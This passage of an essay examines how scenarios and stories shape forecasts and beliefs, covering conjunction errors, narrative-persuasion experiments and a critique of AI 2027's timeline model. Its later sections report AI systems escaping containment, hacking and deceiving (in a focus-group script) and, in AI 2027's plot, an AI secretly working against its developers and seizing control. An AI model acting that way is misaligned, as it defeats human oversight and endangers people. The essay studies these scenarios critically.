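Tetlock thinks this happened because the scenarios became more specific as the experts explored them. For example, Quebec might secede, and then the Maritime provinces might stay close to Ontario while Alberta considered its ties with the United States. Each development was vivid and believable, and the experts found it increasingly hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

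Tetlock divides experts into "foxes", who are open-minded, and "hedgehogs", who rely on a favourite theory. Foxes usually predict better, but in this exercise the people most affected were foxes who specialised in the topic. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities, which protected them from the error, although refusing to imagine alternatives is not generally a good habit. In a separate set of studies, reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with strong theories were also more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly turned out differently.

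The foxes probably also knew enough about Canada to make each story convincing to themselves. If so, this is a concern for scenario authors, because open-minded specialists are the readers they most want to reach.

The total of 158 per cent is an error whatever happened to Canada, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Experts could bring the total down to 100 by dividing every estimate by 1.58, which would turn 40 per cent into about 25 per cent. But if the most vivid outcomes had been inflated the most, their estimates would still be too high relative to the others.

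The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against scenarios. Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to look bad, but the same exercise might have seemed farsighted if the country had broken up.

### When a higher estimate is correct

A defender of scenarios can argue that the story about an invasion of Poland may have given the forecasters in Istanbul who read it useful information, rather than misleading them. The forecasters who saw only the suspension of relations may not have thought of its most likely cause. If so, their estimate of 0.14 per cent was too low.

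One of Tversky and Kahneman's results fits this reply. Forecasters gave a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22 per cent, but gave the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices 0.36 per cent. The gap was smaller than in the Poland example. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that mentioning high prices added less because a large fall in consumption already brings them to mind.

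The reply does not make the two sets of estimates consistent. A forecaster who believes that an invasion followed by a suspension has a probability of 0.47 per cent must give a suspension for any reason a probability at least that high. Someone who learns of a new route to an outcome should therefore raise their estimate for the outcome and keep their estimate for that route no higher than it.

As professional analysts, these forecasters probably already knew that the Soviet Union might invade Poland, which had been under martial law since December 1981. But the first group may not have thought of this when answering a short question about diplomatic relations. The experiment cannot show whether that group overlooked a real danger or the second group exaggerated it.

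The reply is weakest where people saw both statements. The people in Oregon who considered whether Borg would lose the first set saw, on the same page, the statement that he would lose it but win the match. Overlooked information also can't explain the results of a dice game in which 65 per cent of those playing for real money bet on a sequence of colours when they could have chosen a shorter sequence contained within it, which would appear whenever the longer one did.

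How much a scenario should change readers' estimates depends mainly on whether they had already taken its route to the outcome into account. An official who had never considered that a foreign drought could threaten her government may reasonably raise her estimate of that risk after reading the story in the table. A food-security analyst who has studied export bans for years has much less reason to do so, however well the story is told.

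### When multiplying the steps goes wrong

Critics sometimes dismiss a scenario's conclusion because multiplying the probabilities of its steps gives a small number. This can be as misleading as trusting a vivid story, as a forecast about Donald Trump shows.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver described "six stages of doom" that Trump would face on the way to the Republican presidential nomination. The following January, a commenter in *Architects for TRUMP*, an online forum thread, recalled that Silver had given Trump a 2 per cent chance. A candidate with an even chance of surviving each of six stages would have a 1.6 per cent chance of surviving all six, close to the figure the commenter recalled.

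Silver later put Trump's chances of winning the nomination above zero but well below 20 per cent. In May 2016, when only one serious rival remained, he wrote that Trump would win it and admitted that his team had "basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounted.

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's stages gives the right answer only if each is the probability of that stage given that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who survives the first few stages probably has some strength that will help in the later ones.

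Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a candidate's support is durable. If it is, he has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage. If it is a passing fashion, he has a 40 per cent chance each time. When we don't know how the other stages went, his chance of surviving any one stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50 per cent. Multiplying that 50 per cent across six stages gives 1.6 per cent, but his real chance of surviving all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, which is about 11 per cent, or seven times as high. If he survives the first three stages, he has a 77 per cent chance of surviving the fourth.

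Another possible source of the mistake, besides multiplication, is the theory that party insiders effectively choose the nominee. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* blames this theory because analysts committed to it found it hard to accept the polling evidence. The consortium's *Did data journalism lose* dates the point at which observers could have recognised Trump as a serious contender to between July 2015 and January 2016. Trump's victory alone does not prove that 2 per cent was wrong, since events with that probability happen one time in fifty.

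Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps also leaves out other ways the same outcome could happen. In the drought story, the importing country's government might instead fall because of a scandal or a coup. The story has a 26 per cent chance of coming true. If the government has a 15 per cent chance of falling when it does not, the total chance of the government falling is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.15, or about 37 per cent. A critic who reports only the 26 per cent understates the risk for a reader who wants to know whether the government will fall.

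The difference grows when an outcome can come about in many unlikely ways. If there are five independent ways, each with a probability of 10 per cent, the outcome has about a 41 per cent chance of happening. Tversky and Kahneman noted that scenarios also encourage the opposite error. People who imagine a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps tend to overrate its chances because they pay too little attention to the many small things that could go wrong.

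A critic should multiply only the probabilities of the steps that a story's conclusion needs. If three of the six steps in a story were enough for its conclusion, and each had a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of at least 0.51. Likewise, the exact sequence of events in AI 2027 could be very unlikely without making its main warning unlikely.

### What helps people judge better?

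In his essay *Burdensome Details*, online at Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests treating each added detail as a burden. If a story about a future war has China breaking an arms agreement, for instance, the reader should ask how the author knows it will be China. He points out that the forecasters in Istanbul needed to become suspicious at the word "and". A warning about comparing two statements could not have helped them, because each of them saw only one.

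Tversky and Kahneman tested two ways of making people consider the parts separately. They first asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five per cent made the error of giving the combination a higher figure. The error rate fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25 per cent when the researchers instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11 per cent when they used both methods.

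Readers can do something similar with a scenario by imagining 100 futures that start from the present and counting how many still match the story after each event. In the drought story, the harvest fails in 80 of them, and the government bans exports in 64 of those 80.

Training helps with real forecasts too. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2013, in which researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to work with scenarios, while probability training included how to start from the frequency of similar past events and how to average several estimates. In the first year, forecasters with probability training were the most accurate, followed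 by those with scenario training and then those with none.

The differences were modest. The researchers used the Brier score, a measure of squared error that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Among forecasters working alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, so the results provide little evidence about scenarios set many years ahead.

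Still, scenario work improved accuracy here but reduced it in Tetlock's exercise. The training may explain the difference, because it warned forecasters against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that the scenario training covered best and worst cases. The programme ran for four years, with less than an hour of training a year. He considers it a rare exception, because he sees only limited evidence that training can overcome people's biases.

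Another remedy is to consider the opposite. In 1980, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people write down reasons against their answers to general-knowledge questions, and found that people's confidence became more realistic. Mellers and colleagues list this among the promising ways to improve intuitive probabilities. For a scenario, it would mean writing a second story, about as long and detailed, in which the ending does not happen.

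Support theory suggests why this should work better than adding more stories with the same ending. In the earlier example, a list of ways the government could fall raised the reader's estimate from 40 to 57 per cent. If an equally detailed account of how it could survive doubled the support for survival from 3 to 6, her estimate would return to 40 per cent. With only two probabilities to compare, she could also easily check that they add up to 100 per cent.

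In the second story, the importing country might release its grain reserves and borrow money to subsidise bread. If the reader finds this as believable as the riots, she should return to roughly the estimate she had before reading either story, unless she learned something new from one of them.

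## Do stories persuade through evidence or through emotion?

A reader can finish the drought story with the same estimate of the government's chances as before and still be more worried. She might also begin to support larger grain reserves, although neither her estimate nor her worry has changed. A story can affect at least four things:

- whether the risk feels close, so that she can picture a foreign drought affecting her own life
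- how much she worries about it
- how probable she thinks it is
- which policies she supports

Experiments suggest that stories change feelings about a risk more reliably than support for policies. There are fewer results on whether stories change how likely people think the risk is, and those results are more mixed. Evidence and emotion are also hard to separate, because a story that frightens a reader may also tell her something she did not know.

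### How absorption in a story works

People who become absorbed in a story tend to agree with it afterwards. Psychologists call this absorption "narrative transportation". The name comes from Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and returns somewhat changed.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, introduced a questionnaire to measure how absorbed readers are in a story. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. Some statements concern attention, such as whether the reader's mind wandered. Others concern whether the story affected her emotionally and how vividly she could picture particular characters. Two are about whether the events are relevant to her everyday life and whether they have changed her life. A reader who agrees with those two has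 arguably been persuaded by the story already, so part of the link between absorption and agreement may come from the questionnaire itself.

Green and Brock contrast being absorbed in a story with weighing an argument, which people do by testing it against their own knowledge and opinions. Absorbed readers concentrate on the story, which leaves less attention for objections. The story may also feel like something they have lived through, and they may give weight to the views of characters they like. Psychologists have since qualified this account. According to Green and Appel's *Narrative Transportation* (2024), attention rises and falls during a story, and one study found that people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world.

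In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed students judged such killings to be more frequent, averaging 11.4 on an index that combined two eight-option questions, against 10.3 for the less absorbed. They also leaned towards tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A single killing is almost no evidence of how common such killings are, so information probably had little to do with the difference in the students' frequency estimates.

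This experiment compared students who happened to become absorbed in the story with students who did not, so those who already thought the world violent might simply have found it more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs did not predict who became absorbed. In their fourth experiment, they gave some students instructions that made it harder to become involved in a different story. Those students were less absorbed and agreed with the story less, which is better evidence that absorption itself contributes to persuasion.

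It is less clear that absorption stops people from noticing errors. In the second experiment, 69 students went back over the murder story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed students made about 4 circles on average, and the less absorbed about 11. Green and Brock took this as a sign that absorbed readers doubt less. But the story was true, so the students who circled little may have been right. Causation could also run the other way, with readers becoming absorbed because a story seems realistic. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a later study, found that absorption and perceived realism were correlated among 152 students, which fits causation in either direction.

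### Does it matter whether readers think a story is true?

Green and Brock told some students that the murder story came from a newspaper and others that it was fiction from a literary magazine. The label made no difference to how absorbed they became, and usually none to what they believed afterwards. But many students had not registered the label. In the first experiment, about a third gave the wrong answer or did not know when asked which kind of story they had read.

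Among students who remembered the label, a few differences appeared, but in opposite directions. In the first experiment, those who thought the story was fiction judged violence to be more likely. In the second, those who thought it was a newspaper report agreed more with what the story implied about psychiatric patients and about whether crime pays.

Scenario authors often use similar labels. Kokotajlo, for example, calls AI 2027 a best guess. If readers of policy scenarios behave like these students, a disclaimer on the first page will do little to limit what they take from the story.

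### When stories work better than facts

The effect of stories is real but moderate. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined earlier studies in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives*. They reported the following correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it:

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 0.17 |
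| Attitudes | 40 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 0.23 |

If half the people in a study hear a story, correlations of this size mean that the average person who heard it agrees with it more than about two-thirds of the others do. The figure for behaviour is the highest, but it comes from only five studies. The analysis doesn't show that stories persuade better than arguments.

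Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) compared anecdotes with statistics in another meta-analysis, *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the issue involved a severe threat, concerned their health or affected them personally, and less persuasive when people were less engaged. A story about a catastrophe may therefore be more persuasive than statistics to people who fear for their own safety, but not to an official calmly comparing risks to other people.

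Whether a story persuades better than a plain list of facts also depends on how strong the facts are. In *Strategic Storytelling* (2020), Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker gave people either a list of facts about a product or a story containing the same facts. Some people read strong facts, such as that a phone could survive a fall of 30 feet, and others read weak ones, such as that it could survive a fall of 3 feet. The story was more persuasive than the list when the facts were weak, but less persuasive when they were strong. Krause and Rucker think this is because people examine facts less closely inside a story, so the strength of the facts affects them less.

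If that holds for policy, an author with good evidence should also present it outside the story, where readers will examine it. A reader who finds a scenario convincing can list its facts and ask whether they would persuade her without the story. However, judging a treaty is very different from buying a phone, and officials may read more critically than shoppers.

### Making a distant risk feel close

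Many scenario authors want readers to see how a remote danger would affect them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about such a danger in their own lives. The program writes an opening based on a participant's answers about her circumstances, then suggests a few words whenever she pauses, which she can accept or ignore.

In the first experiment, with 1,007 adults, some participants spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894 adults, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an expert-written story on the same topic or to use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

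The table gives the advantage of writing about the risk over each alternative, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Reading an expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Reading an expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
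| Policy attitudes | Writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The program made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount. Reading AI 2027 is more like reading the expert-written stories, one of which was a scenario from a NATO workshop. Subtracting the table's first row from its second suggests that reading one of those stories made the risk feel closer by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, compared with writing about something unrelated.

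Part of this effect may have come from learning. When participants in the satellite experiment explained what had worked, about a third of their useful comments were about things they had not realised depended on satellites, such as card payments. Someone who learns such a fact from a story has a good reason to feel closer to the risk.

Participants sometimes reacted differently to the same detail. Some found that the 14-month wait made the consequences concrete, while others thought it too long to believe. One person called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." The program also invented personal details and once suggested calling an aunt who had died.

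Absorption explained less than transportation theory predicts. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the writers with people who had read the expert stories, and estimated that most of the indirect effect on attitudes ran through closeness alone and hardly any through absorption alone. But they measured all three together at the end, so they could not establish which came first.

Making people care about others in the future may not make the future feel close. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual climate report or letters that an AI had written as if from 2050. Some letters were written as if by a stranger and others as if by the parent's own child. Every version described one future with strong climate policies and one without.

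The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050. But parents who read them were about as likely as other parents to say that climate change would mostly affect people they did not know, and about as uncertain of its effects. A letter from their own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

The comparison has a problem because the researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures, excluding almost a third of those who had passed the earlier checks. That left 659 parents in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the letters put off certain kinds of parents, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

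### Which stories make people worry?

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes Tabi Ward's study of short stories about AI risks. Ward's team asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were before and after reading one story. The stories covered risks such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics.

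Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after those about a single victim. People rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference, although one chart caption in the post states the opposite. The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports.

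The difference between the two versions is good evidence that having a single victim has a small effect. The general rise in concern is harder to interpret, because the post mentions no control group that read something unrelated. Some people may have reported more concern the second time because the first question had made them think about AI.

A date should also affect how close a risk feels, so we might expect authors who want to alarm people to choose a near one. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports on an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they showed 2,440 American adults a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions. Three groups saw a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth saw no date.

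Only the text dated 2060 significantly raised worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people found the distant date more credible. The university's account is inconsistent, since it also reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. The effect was small in either version, so an earlier date does not reliably increase worry. AI has improved a great deal since March 2024, and people might now find an early date easier to believe.

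Powdthavee and colleagues also asked parents how fearful they felt about climate change. The letters increased empathy but made no significant difference to fear. Parents who felt more fear tended to support climate policy more, but they also differed from other parents in many other ways, so this does not show that frightening parents would change what they support.

### What moves estimates of probability?

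Carroll's experiments suggested that people judge an event more likely after imagining it. But parents who read the climate letters thought the good future less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale if the letter came from a stranger and 0.30 if it came from their child. The letters had little effect on how likely they thought the bad future was. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. The contrast between the two futures may have made success seem harder to achieve.

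Experts' views seem hard to change with any short text. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four texts. One text was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future of AI, and another was an ordinary WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

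After reading, the experts were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. They responded to Aschenbrenner's text much as they did to the WIRED article. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. One expert complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

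Arguments do not necessarily persuade better than stories. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal American poll by AI Impacts, each person read one argument that AI is dangerous. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose by about 1.3 per cent, and 65 per cent of people did not change their answer. The pollsters included a supposed argument about AI and music production as a control, and it performed much like the others. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

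Larger changes came after a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk and then answered questions and objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's survey answers from before and after the event. The respondents' average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

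Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. In experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people less familiar with a topic also generally changed their views more. This would happen if stories and talks persuade by supplying information, because newcomers have more to learn, but it would also happen if newcomers were less able to spot a weak claim.

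In Tetlock's exercise on Canada, open-minded specialists were the most affected, which seems to contradict this. But they explored several futures in detail, whereas Field's experts read a brief passage by someone else.

A story about a real event gives people another reason to change their estimate. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to think catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The argument from expert opinion had also done worst in the AI Impacts poll.

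For the second round, the consultants replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI system had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable effect and that participants no longer found future dangers implausible.

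The participants were probably responding to evidence as well as to the drama. An AI system is more likely to break out of its test environment if companies cannot control advanced AI than if they can, so the incident should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that they cannot. How much it should raise her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends on further steps, such as whether companies could stop a more capable system in time.

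The comparison is weak as an experiment. Engagious does not give the number of participants or describe a control group. The second script also differed in other ways, openly acknowledging that AI risk can sound like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The consultants cannot say exactly how much of the change came from the incident.

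### Why worry does not always become support for a policy

People can accept that a risk is serious and still doubt that a proposed policy would reduce it, or object to the cost. They can also support a policy for reasons unrelated to the risk in a story. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six proposed measures on AI whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives were more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

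The job-loss and climate experiments found no change in policy support. Moving the arrival of AI from 2060 to 2026 did not increase Americans' support for retraining or a universal basic income. Parents who read letters from the future supported a package of climate policies about as much as those who read the report, with differences of 0.01 and 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also offered each parent a 50-cent bonus to keep or give to a reforestation charity, and the letters had no significant effect on donations.

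The satellite experiment is the clearest exception. People who wrote about an attack on satellites became considerably more supportive of spending on satellite security and more willing to oppose cuts to it, while writing about delayed medical care had little effect on attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think most people already had firmer views on science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes to it. The results for the letters fit this explanation, because climate policy is also familiar and divisive in the United States.

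But the two experiments also measured attitudes differently, which may explain part of the gap between the topics. For science funding, the researchers asked only two questions, one about how much American science had benefited the participant and one about the share of federal spending that should go to medical research. For satellites, they asked seven questions, which were more specific and covered importance, spending and voting.

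The expert-written stories changed policy attitudes much less than the writing program did. By the same kind of subtraction as before, reading one changed attitudes by about 0.13 standard deviations for satellites and by slightly less than zero for science funding, compared with writing about something unrelated. Yet these stories had made the risks feel closer by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. An author who hopes to change policy with an ordinary scenario should likewise expect it to change policy attitudes much less than it changes how close the risks feel.

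A personal story can also distract people from the policy. Some participants in the science experiment said they focused on their own medical problem and thought less about research funding as a public question. Others complained that the satellite story described the disruption without explaining how better policy could prevent it. A scenario meant to build support for a policy probably needs to show the policy working, or failing because it wasn't adopted, as well as the harm.

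### Do readers become more accurate?

Few studies of persuasive stories test whether readers end up closer to the truth. Most of the experiments on AI and climate stories measured how people felt or what they supported, usually within minutes of reading. A rise in concern is a success for someone who wants to spread a warning, but it improves readers' judgement only if they were too complacent before.

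Banerjee and Momsen (2025), in *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, asked 2,346 American adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much current carbon dioxide levels harm the environment. Each person then read a short AI-written text that stressed the harms of carbon dioxide, stressed its benefits or reached no conclusion. Texts about harms raised the average rating by about 6 points, while texts about benefits lowered it by about 19, even though an earlier group had found both kinds similarly credible.

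The misleading texts therefore shifted people's ratings about three times as far as the texts that agreed with the scientific evidence. The average rating started at about 64, so ratings had more room to fall than to rise, but that explains only part of the gap. None of the texts significantly changed how much effort people then put into a dull number task that raised money for carbon offsets. The texts linked facts together but had no characters and little plot, so the result may not apply to longer stories.

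Fiction can also teach people false facts. Green and Brock cite an experiment by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice in which readers seemed to absorb claims such as "mental illness is contagious" from a story. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) tested this in *Learning Facts from Fiction*. People read short stories that contained true and false statements about the world, then took a general-knowledge test. They gave more correct answers after reading true statements and more wrong answers after reading false ones.

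Policy scenarios mix true and false information in the same way. A story about AI may describe a real law accurately but misstate how chips are made, and a reader who knows little about either subject may remember both claims. Marsh and her colleagues also found that people often believed they had known the story's facts, including the false ones, before they read it. Readers who want to check what a scenario taught them therefore can't rely on remembering where they learned it.

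## How well did AI 2027 work as a forecast and as a story?

AI 2027 combines measurable trends with guesses about machines that did not yet exist, and it puts dates on both. Enough of those dates have passed for readers to check the early part, but the warning depends mostly on events from 2027 onwards.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. Kokotajlo's co-authors included Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student. Scott Alexander described himself in *Introducing AI 2027* as a part-time volunteer.

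Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The authors began with the present, wrote what they thought would happen in the next few months, and carried on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

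Five longer forecasts accompany the story, covering computing power, security at AI companies, the goals AI systems might develop, the date of the first superhuman coder, and the speed of progress after that. According to Lifland, it is roughly true that the forecasts for computing power and AI goals came first and the story illustrates them. For goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one in the story, though he recalled giving it only a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

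When the writing began, the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI. He held that view before METR, a group that measures AI abilities, published the data behind the timelines forecast. The forecasts of dates and speed came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mainly explain the authors' reasoning.

### What happens in the story

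The main characters are two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

| Date | Events in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | Companies sell AI agents that can order food or write code but often bungle the job |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50 per cent faster |
| Mid 2026 | China's government begins to pool the work of its AI companies |
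| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | OpenBrain makes about a year of progress on algorithms every month |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human AI researcher and secretly works against the company |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 |

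The story then splits. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor to serve its own goals. Governments come to rely on AI for almost everything. The United States and China agree to hand over to a single AI that combines the aims of both countries' systems, unaware that neither system shares human goals. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

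In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months moving to a safer design that happens to work. The American AI is now trustworthy, though China's still isn't. People survive, but very few of them may hold power. The authors thought this ending was less likely. They included it to show what success might require and because they worried that a single ending would make them look too certain.

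### Why the story ran ahead of its authors' expectations

When the authors published AI 2027, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Their median dates were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and about 2031 for Lifland.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 per cent thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. She could honestly write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 while thinking there was a 70 per cent chance that it would arrive after that year.

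Many readers took the year in AI 2027's title as the authors' central estimate, and some felt misled when they learned otherwise. The authors added a note to the website in November 2025 to explain the difference. The site describes the leap in ability during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", which refers to how fast AI would improve once it reached a certain level, but a reader could easily apply the phrase to the date.

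Lifland admitted in an online reply to another critic that the team probably should have made its uncertainty about dates clearer at release. He suggested that they could also have moved the story to a later year once Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. This was a failure of presentation, since the team's actual view was more cautious than the story implied. It mattered because the experiments on labelled stories suggest that readers often miss disclaimers.

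AI 2027 does not choose the most likely event at every step, for a good reason. Lifland told AXRP that such a story would be too normal. If each month brings a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event, then most likely nothing extraordinary will happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, although each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

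### An objection to the timeline model

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the code and reasoning behind the timelines forecast, objecting, among other things, to the shape of a curve.

METR tests AI systems on software tasks and measures how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability, which is 80 per cent in this forecast. *AI 2027* reports that time horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months after that. The forecasters extended this trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set this horizon at 10 years of human work.

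The best AI time horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes. If it doubled every four months, it would reach only 16 hours two years later. For a superhuman coder to arrive by March 2027, the doublings would have to speed up.

Lifland recalled giving about 45 per cent weight to steady exponential growth, 45 per cent to "superexponential" growth and 10 per cent to something slower. In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second took 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is therefore:

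4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the curve shoots up to infinity before the end of 2028.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 |
| 10 | about 6 working weeks | 29 |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 40 |
| 30 | about 134,000 working years | 43 |

Measurements of what AI can do today have little influence on the date this formula predicts. An AI with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches Lifland's threshold after about 37 months. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, reaches it only eight months later. The full model also speeds up progress to account for AI's help with research, which brings the date forward in both the exponential and the superexponential versions.

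Titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve to METR's 11 data points. The two curves matched the past about equally well, so past data alone could not show which was right. But in 2030, titotal's curve gave a time horizon of a few months, while AI 2027's type of curve had already reached infinity.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid a $500 bounty for them. They also replaced a graph on the website because the original curve had not come from their model. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use to make plans. Titotal offered none and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

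Lifland gives two reasons to expect AI time horizons, the length of tasks AIs can complete, to grow faster than exponentially. First, an AI that beats the best humans at everything should beat them at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which steady exponential growth would never reach. Second, he thinks an AI needs many new skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones, but few to go from 100-year projects to 500-year ones.

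This is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it does not show that it will begin before 2027 or how strong it will be. If each doubling took 2 per cent less time than the last, instead of 10 per cent less, the formula would put the infinite horizon almost 19 years away.

Revisions to the forecast addressed part of the problem. They treated the 10 per cent figure as uncertain, and by July 2025 they had pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by 1.5 years. A later model ties progress to "effective compute" rather than directly to the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms and data, so progress in the model slows if investment does.

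In the later model, Lifland gives superexponential growth 90 per cent of the weight, twice as much as before. He set its strength partly by judging how much harder some tasks are than others, without knowing what date his answers would imply, and partly by checking the fit with past data. He acknowledges that changing this number can move the forecast a great deal. Titotal was therefore right about the main point. The model can show which assumptions lead to 2027, but the most important of them is a judgement that the data barely test.

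### Would only one side have better technology?

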